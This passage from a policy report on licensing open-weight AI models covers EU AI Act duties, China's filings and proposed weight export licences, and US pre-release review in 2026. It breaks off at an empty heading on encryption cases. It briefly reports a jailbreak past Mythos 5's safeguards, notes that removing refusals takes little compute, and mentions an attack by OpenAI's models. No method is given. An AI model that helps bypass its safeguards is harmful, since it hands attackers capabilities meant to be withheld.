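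Any effect of a state law is unlikely to be confined to that state. A closed company can refuse customers in one state, at least roughly, and still serve the rest of the country, but a developer that publishes weights cannot keep the files out of a state, even if its licence excludes it. A developer that found one large state's liability rule intolerable might therefore withhold its weights everywhere. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would replace the California, New York and Illinois laws with federal rules. That would reduce the risk, but it might also end these state experiments before anyone could measure their results.

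## Open models under the rules of the European Union and China

Unlike the United States, the European Union and China already have general AI rules that apply to developers of open-weight models. The EU does not require approval before release and excuses many open models from some of the paperwork. China requires clearance for services offered to its public, but not for publishing weights. In October 2026, however, the Chinese government proposed an export licence that would apply to weights directly.

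### The European duties and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. Olmo 3 32B and Apertus 70B are both well above that threshold, so the rules can affect academic developers whom a frontier threshold would miss.

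Since August 2025, a developer that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The Act's exemption for free and open-source models removes the documentation duties and the need for a representative. Anyone can examine a published model, so there is less reason to demand a private file about it. Developers must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, because the weights reveal little about the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute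 the model, but may keep the training data and code private. Some models therefore count as open-source under the Act but only as open-weight under stricter definitions.

Many open-weight models still fail to qualify because of their licences. Under the guidelines, a developer may require users to credit it, but it loses the exemption if it forbids commercial use, makes the largest users obtain a separate licence, or charges for access to the model. DeepSeek's recent models should qualify because they use the permissive MIT licence. Meta's Llama licence should fail because companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot for Kimi K3, so that model probably fails too.

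### An open model on either side of the European line

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning their most advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Published weights let a regulator see how a model is built, but they don't show that anyone has tested whether it could help a criminal. According to the Act's preamble, compliance may also be harder to secure once an open model has been released.

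Suppose an American company is training a model with 60 billion active parameters to publish under the Apache 2.0 licence. Training on 27 trillion tokens would take 6 × 60 billion × 27 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. One trillion more tokens would bring the total to about 1.01 × 10²⁵. The extra text would add less than 4% to the training run and probably make little difference to what the model can do, but it would considerably change the company's duties.

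| Duty | Closed model, 27 trillion tokens | Open model, 27 trillion tokens | Open or closed model, 28 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Documentation for regulators and downstream companies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Testing, and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
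| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model | No | No | Yes |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No |

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. If it planned to use 28 trillion tokens from the start, it would have to give notice long before it had a model to publish. It can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it keeps the extra duties unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it.

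An open developer can carry out most of these duties. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, the security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights. The code also asks developers to decide before releasing a model whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on that decision. The office does not have to approve the decision. A developer that publishes a dangerous model may later face an order or a fine, so the system relies on standards and penalties rather than licensing.

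The duty to reduce risks is the hardest for open developers to satisfy, because they cannot rely on monitoring their users. The Act could therefore prevent some open releases without mentioning them, but only if the developer or the Commission concludes that the risk is too high.

### People who modify a model

The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies another developer's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the total used in both rounds of training Apertus 1.5 70B. Almost no university laboratory or start-up could use that much compute. A student who fine-tunes a very large open model therefore doesn't inherit the duties of the company that trained it, but might under the FRONTIER Act.

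A modifier often can't find out how much compute the original developer used. In that case, the guidelines instead use a third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. Even the lower figure is about five times what eight A100 GPUs running at full speed could do in a month.

This rule protects small developers well but is a poor way to find the people who make a model more dangerous. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of its training compute, so someone who does only that will not become a provider. Under the AI Act, the original developer keeps the main responsibility for preparing for such changes, though other laws may punish what the person does with the altered model.

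### The research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and development on a model before its release. A university can therefore train a large model to study how models memorise text, share the model within the project and publish its findings without becoming a provider under the Act.

A model published for general use has purposes other than research, but a university might still argue that it has not put the model on the market. Under the Act, that requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include supply free of charge. The argument would be fairly strong for a laboratory that sells nothing and publishes its model alongside a paper. It would be weaker for a project that encourages companies to build products on its model, as the Apertus team does.

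Such a project can still use the open-source exemption if its model has a suitable licence and was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The remaining work is modest. A well-documented academic project should find the training summary easy to write, and the Apertus team has already published its data. Above 10²⁵ operations, a university that counted as a provider would have the same duties as OpenAI or Google.

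### Enforcement, and models withheld from Europe

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a consortium with little income could still face the €15 million maximum. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will treat open developers. An order to recall a published model would have the same weakness as the emergency orders proposed in Washington.

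Some developers had already kept open models out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, there because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection law and whether it could train on Europeans' posts, not the AI Act. It continued to offer text-only models in Europe. Its licences for Llama 4 and the multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 then denied rights to people living in the EU and companies based there, although Europeans could use products that contained the models.

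Meta's decision is good evidence that legal uncertainty can deter an open release even without a licence requirement, but it is little evidence about the effect of the AI Act's own rules. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The AI Act cannot fully explain these exclusions either, because it does not apply in the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds an excluded model into a product and sells it in the EU can become the model's provider, so the exclusion moves legal risk from the developer to European businesses.

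Some European researchers would like stricter rules. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, the Brussels think tank CFG proposes release tiers that would require stronger evidence of safety as the risks increased. For some frontier models, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, and they would apply for access much as they now do for sensitive biomedical data. CFG also wants European governments to use their purchasing budgets to support open-weight developers. The restricted tier would help universities more than withholding the weights entirely, but it would not be open release.

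### China's clearance of public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, officials put most public chatbots in this category, and a provider cannot fully launch one to the public until they accept its filing, so the filing works as a licence.

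Under technical requirements from 2024, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment, covering 31 kinds of risk, from threats to the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Testers sample at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator, reported that 302 services had completed filing by the end of 2024.

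The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train a model and run experiments on it without filing. The measures do not list publishing weights as a regulated activity, and a file on a download site is not obviously a service that generates content. But anyone in China who uses those weights to run a public chatbot needs clearance. Under the 2024 requirements, companies that build a service on another developer's model must use one that has been through filing. An open developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its model therefore has a good reason to file, even if publication alone doesn't require it.

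A model can complete China's generative AI filing and still be released openly. In July 2026 the China Meteorological Administration published the full weights of Fenghe, a weather model with more than 100 billion parameters that it had developed with Z.AI and others. Fenghe had already completed its filing, according to etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】中國氣象局千億參數級氣象模型「風和」啟動全球開源計劃* (2026). A state agency would presumably have less trouble with the process than a start-up, so this example doesn't show how easy it is for other developers to do both.

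### What China's open models prove

China has required clearance for public AI services since 2023, and its companies have become the leading publishers of open weights. In July 2026, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* judged that Chinese laboratories provided nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish their strongest models or have recently done so, and Alibaba's Qwen family is among the most downloaded. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights 11 days later. China's example disproves the broadest version of the critics' claim, that requiring official clearance for AI must end open models.

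The Chinese example doesn't show that a licence to publish weights would be harmless. A Chinese company can meet the conditions for its chatbot by filtering answers on its own servers, and it can change the filters if officials complain. Someone outside China can download the weights and run them without the filters. The assessment measures how the service responds, not what a stranger could make the model do after further training. It therefore doesn't test the conditions that cause most trouble for open developers, such as lasting safeguards and the ability to recall a model.

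Government policy also favours open models. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July 2026 that countries should encourage open source. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, sees this as an effort to win foreign users and create a market for Chinese technology, according to 聯合新聞網's *德媒：中國宣揚開放普惠 與美競逐AI治理主導權* (2026). Companies also have their own reasons to release models openly, since free weights can bring customers to a paid service. Chinese developers might have published as much, or more, without the 2023 measures.

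Differences among Chinese companies are more informative than a comparison between China and the United States. ByteDance keeps the weights of its leading models private, and in spring 2026 Alibaba withheld those of its best model for the first time, while DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish theirs. All four companies work under the same service rules, so Transpacifica interpreted Alibaba's change as a business decision. The rules don't seem to have determined which companies publish weights and which withhold them.

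Transpacifica also noted that the Chinese government already had the power to limit open releases and had not used it. The government could therefore start restricting developers without a new law. That same month, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models, including open ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

### The export licence proposed in October 2026

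On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. Companies could not export 6 of them at all and would need a licence for the other 17. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists model weights, source code and architecture among the technologies that would need a licence if the model meets any of three tests:

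- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models above the parameter line. The article's wording suggests that, to be controlled, a model must also have been trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm, reads the tests as alternatives, as Akin does, so training on important data is a separate ground for control.

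The parameter test would cover open models that a compute threshold misses. K3 uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so its training compute was probably far below 10²⁶ operations. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would not be covered unless it ranked in the top ten. That ranking would change as competitors released new models, so a developer might not know whether it needed a licence until shortly before release. The parameter threshold would cover more models each year. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

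A Chinese company would need an export licence to send foreigners the weights of a restricted model, but not to sell them access through an API or an app. This would favour closed models, as critics of licensing fear, except that the draft largely removes the disadvantage for open releases. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, and a developer making a restricted model public for the first time could get an automatic licence. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an account of the ministry's statement in the state newspaper Global Times, says such exports could proceed upon registration.

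An automatic licence suits open release much better than the ordinary one, which assumes a foreign customer. Under China's existing rules, officials have 30 working days to approve an export in principle and another 15 to decide on the licence once there is a signed contract, which an open release does not have. If the automatic licence works as the ministry describes, it will be more like registration than permission. However, Akin notes that the government has not released all the details, so it is unclear whether officials could delay or refuse an application. The automatic licence would also cover only restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a tool for generating malicious code that fell under one of the outright bans.

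An interim duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on the day of the announcement. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts licensing model weights for use abroad as an export that companies must register. Six days after the announcement, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and the Chinese company MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to etnet 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). The account also quoted lawyers who said officials had changed the draft in response to companies' concerns. This is a favorable official account of two leading companies, but it shows that registration need not delay a release for long.

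Other companies became more cautious that autumn. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the hacking abilities of new models. The timing suggests the proposal had some influence, but Alibaba had withheld a flagship months before the draft appeared, and Z.AI had carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist said that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm, which would be a reason for caution under any law.

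The public comment period ended on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as proposed. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so. If the final rules keep the automatic licence, a refused or unanswered application would be the first real evidence of how China treats a licence to publish weights.

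## Pre-release review in the United States in 2026 and the dispute over banning open weights

The United States has no counterpart to China's proposed licence for exporting weights, and Congress has not required anyone to get approval before releasing a model. Yet by the end of June 2026 one leading American company had withdrawn its best models because of a government letter, and another was holding back its newest. The Trump administration brought this about without a new law, through a voluntary review programme and some existing export-control powers.

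### The order of 2 June

The administration was mainly worried about hacking. Anthropic had warned in April that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws. In May President Trump declined to sign a draft order that would have given the government access to such models for 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days, the only substantive change according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

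*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The director uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model will qualify, though it could with a compute threshold. The developer can ask the government, then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Officials and the developer can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

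Every step is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for activities including the development, publication and release of new models. This disclaimer limits only that section of the order, so it does not affect powers that officials already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

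Davis Wright Tremaine had already wondered whether officials would use the review to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers. The firm also noted that a classified threshold lets the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public.

### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic shortly after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. His letter, which News Times (2026) quotes from a Bloomberg report, required "an individually-validated license" before the company exported either model to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States, because export law treats giving foreigners controlled technology there as a "deemed export". Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's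 nationality in real time, as Khawam explains, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to RANE (2026), the order followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5's abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Defense Mirror's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute.

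The letter relied on two legal grounds (Mayer Brown, 2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department inform a particular company that certain exports need a licence, through what lawyers call an "is informed" notice. The notice takes effect without a general rule that other companies could read beforehand.

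Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. The Harvard Law Review calls this unsettled, because a customer abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply while the model stays on the company's servers. The theory is stronger for a private transfer of weights, because sending a file of weights to a foreign customer looks much more like an ordinary export.

Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. If he is right, the department can impose a licence requirement on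 a single model very quickly and with few outside checks.

The department relaxed the shutdown after about two weeks. Lutnick allowed the models back on a limited basis in late June, after Anthropic had addressed the risks that concerned the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The ban had ended by early August.

### OpenAI's wait, and whether this was licensing

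On 29 June the journalist Timothy Lee reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) argued that the delay showed officials were setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. In August, Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI had delayed its latest tools while the administration finished the framework.

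OpenAI waited even though no statute required it to. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if somebody raised safety concerns afterwards. They had just seen in the Anthropic case what the government could do. The order's wording had not changed since 2 June, but by late June companies had much more reason to accept a "voluntary" review.

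It is less certain that OpenAI was waiting for permission in the strict sense. A developer may delay a model for a month to get help with testing or to stay on good terms with officials, and still intend to release it whatever they find. Mayer Brown quotes a developer's statement about working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", which suggests that the company expected to go through the review again. The clearest evidence of de facto licensing would be a company dropping a release because officials objected. If a company instead released its model over their objection and faced no consequences, that would be the clearest evidence against it. Neither is publicly known to have happened under the voluntary review.

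Lee's term also fits Anthropic poorly, because Lutnick's letter imposed an actual licence requirement, though one that applied to foreign users and rested on disputed authority. So the term describes OpenAI's position in June reasonably well but overstates how much of the industry was affected. Ramkumar's sources expected the finished framework to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part.

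### Reviewing a model that nobody can withdraw

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights instead of selling access, it could not have withdrawn the model after the letter of 12 June. A review of an open-weight model is therefore useful only if it finishes before the developer publishes the weights.

The June order does not prevent such a review. Its sequence of access, first for the government, then for trusted partners and then for the public, could suit an open release quite well. Z.AI voluntarily used a similar sequence when it gave GLM-5.3 to security partners before publishing the weights. Thirty days is longer than the 11 days Moonshot took between announcing Kimi K3 and releasing its weights, but a company could plan for the delay. An open-ended wait, like the one OpenAI faced while officials were still designing the framework, would be much worse for an open developer whose model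 may be out of date within months.

The administration decided to leave open models out of the framework. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told companies that it covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. According to The Straits Times, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at about that time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

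No open-weight model is publicly known to have gone through the review. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models, but the framework concerns their closed ones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That finding is useful to defenders, but it came too late to affect the model's release.

The framework therefore burdened closed models and spared open ones, the opposite of what critics of licensing had predicted. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that this does not justify exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. A hacking threshold set at the level of the best closed models would exclude nearly every open developer anyway. Applying it to the few open-weight models that reach it would not affect most universities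 and start-ups, but the developers it covered could not avoid the wait.

The framework's secrecy is another problem. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its release in September. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had previewed it with selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The exemption limits the immediate harm to those developers, but if officials later extend the review to open models, the large closed companies will already know how it works.

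### Proposals to ban Chinese open models

While officials were finishing the framework, a separate dispute began over whether Americans should be allowed to use Chinese open models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, matched leading American models in several areas at a lower price. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day.

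The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, lists the options officials discussed, including sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The idea predates K3. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

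Senator Hawley had gone further in January 2025 with the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. The bill would have prohibited importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with penalties taken from export law of up to 20 years in prison. Many commentators read this as covering downloads of a Chinese model's weights, a fairly natural reading although the bill was not written specifically about downloads. It would also have barred Americans from joint AI research with many Chinese institutions. Congress did not pass it. The bill is a poor example of AI licensing because it was a trade prohibition with no approval process, but it would have shut American researchers out of many of the strongest open-weight models.

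A ban would be difficult to apply. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how one would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a version of the model that an American start-up had improved. With tens of thousands of derivatives, many businesses would struggle to trace their model's origin. A ban on cloud hosting would be easier to enforce because there are few large hosts, but it would mainly affect customers who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, such as university laboratories with a handful of GPUs.

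Officials could also discourage use without prohibiting it. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large companies instead of models, predicted a policy of "fear, uncertainty, and doubt" in which "you just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off." A bank might then drop a Chinese model because of a security warning, even though using it remained legal. A source close to the government told Axios about a similar approach involving procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. Shutting models out through deterrence would be hard to challenge because no official would have made a decision about any particular model.

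Ball also argued that free open-weight models could remove the revenue companies need to pay for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answers that if customers still pay for the best models, free substitutes pose little threat, and if they stop paying, they have decided that the extra ability is not worth the price. It gives more credence to the trade complaint that China is exporting subsidised products built partly on stolen work. But that complaint concerns how Chinese companies obtained their models, so it gives no reason to restrict an American university that trains and publishes its own.

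### The industry letter

American companies that use open models objected quickly. On 22 July the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies published a letter. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Two days later, a longer list of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed afterwards.

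The letter's signatories argue on economic grounds that open weights let universities and businesses build on advanced models without training their own, keep control of their data, and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argue that open weights give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers and let outsiders find and repair flaws. They acknowledge that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, and call for "avoiding premature restrictions on open models". They do not discuss testing before release, so a company could accept or reject such testing without contradicting the letter.

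OpenAI signed the letter and told the New York Times that open and closed models both have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework rather than an argument against openness. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Both accounts could be true, because a company can support American open models while opposing Chinese ones.

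### Anthropic's reply and the charge of capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in late July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He worries about an authoritarian government building the most powerful AI, which it could do without publishing anything, and about criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He argued that barring legitimate American businesses from using Chinese weights would prevent neither. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

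He proposed three other measures: stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He praised industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He doubted the letter's claim that openness necessarily helps defenders.

Anthropic's post does not specify what should happen to a model that tests badly, so it is unclear whether the testing would amount to licensing. In June the company had said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Together, the two statements suggest a system in which officials could refuse some open releases. Such a system would be much narrower than a ban on all open weights, but close enough to licensing to raise the same questions about baselines and burdens of proof.

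In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Sacks was complaining about state laws, but opponents of Anthropic's testing proposal make much the same accusation. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has described the leading laboratories' safety campaign as a moat to keep competitors out, according to AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage*.

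Anthropic would probably benefit from tests that are harder for open models to pass, but this does not show that the tests are unnecessary. The company's opponents also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their cloud services. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" that was mostly about money and market power. The details of a proposal are better evidence of regulatory capture than its supporters' motives. A threshold that exempts small developers is evidence against capture, while a pass mark that assumes continuous monitoring of users would be evidence for it.

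The administration backed away from a broad ban after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, Washington had not added any over distillation.

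### What export controls can reach

Adding a company to the Entity List would have had little effect on its published models in any case, because the list restricts what Americans may send to a company but not what they may download from it. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models.

American export rules also generally exempt published technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework controlled exports of the most advanced models' weights, but it exempted any model that its developer had published. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks", which left room for the department to change its position later. A company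 would have needed permission to send its weights privately to a foreign customer, but not to post the same files publicly.

An "is informed" letter worded like Lutnick's, if sent before publication, would seem to forbid uploading weights to a public website, because that makes them available to foreigners. The developer could argue that the regulations don't cover published technology, and officials could reply that the model was not yet published when they sent the letter. No known case has tested these arguments. Just Security points out that real export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

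| Where the control applies | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's weights | A licence can stop private transfers abroad; whether it can stop publication is unsettled | The 2025 weights rule exempted them |
| Cloud companies | Can limit access to a hosted model | Can stop large American hosts, but not private copies |
| American users | Nothing to download yet | A ban would bind law-abiding users, but derivatives are hard to trace |
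| Chips and rented computing | Can delay or prevent training | Can affect only the next model |

Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and chips are the most obvious one because a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres anywhere in the world that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The rule covers the kind of arrangement that Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation described when interviewed in the Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. He said that the White House had traced Kimi K3's training to servers in Thailand.

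The limit is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s perform about 7.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

10²⁵ ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.35 × 10⁷ seconds, or about five months

Real training runs often achieve less than half the rated speed, so a year or more is a better estimate. A Chinese developer renting just under the limit at one site could still train a model around the European threshold of 10²⁵, but too slowly to keep up with its rivals. The rule restricts Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, and puts no condition on American open releases. It also formally rescinded the Diffusion Framework, which contained the only American export control written specifically for model weights. The department says it never enforced the framework.

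### From the September accord to December

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits. It is voluntary and creates no penalties or government certification, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains. Unlike the August framework, it includes two prominent publishers of open weights, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, but Meta cannot monitor downloaded copies. The accord has no separate provision for published weights.

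AI Central notes that the accord leaves room to "codify" its measures into law over time, and warns that open-weight developers would then have to build compliance systems that the signatories already have. The effect on them would depend largely on whether Congress limited the duty to monitor deployment to models the developer controls. For now the accord is a set of promises, and at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

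Pressure against Chinese open models had meanwhile grown in Congress. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a seven-month investigation, which included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The committees compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove, and warned that AI models could be harder to replace because users adapt and rename them. They also reported an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

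That finding makes the exemption for open models harder to justify, although including them in the voluntary review would not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing GLM-5.3. The committees mainly recommend building competitive American open models, tracking which models businesses use, sharing information about threats, penalising illicit distillation and setting lasting rules with allies. If American companies follow the first recommendation and publish models as capable as GLM-5.3, the government will have to decide whether to test them before release or keep exempting them.

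## Whether the US Constitution allows a licence to publish weights

If the government required a licence to publish weights, a developer could challenge the requirement in court under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech or of the press. American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which ban speech before it happens. The classic example is a rule that nobody may print a book until an official has approved it. A licence to publish weights looks similar, because an official could stop a developer from releasing a file to the public.

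A licence to operate an AI service is more like a bank's licence, since the company keeps its weights and the government regulates what it does for customers. But the service produces text, so licensing it can also raise a free-speech question. After the Commerce Department restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter Eternally Radical Idea, called the controls "a prior restraint or a licensing system", although Anthropic had published no weights. A developer that publishes weights can also claim that the weights themselves are speech. Courts considered a similar claim about encryption software in the 1990s.

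### The encryption cases

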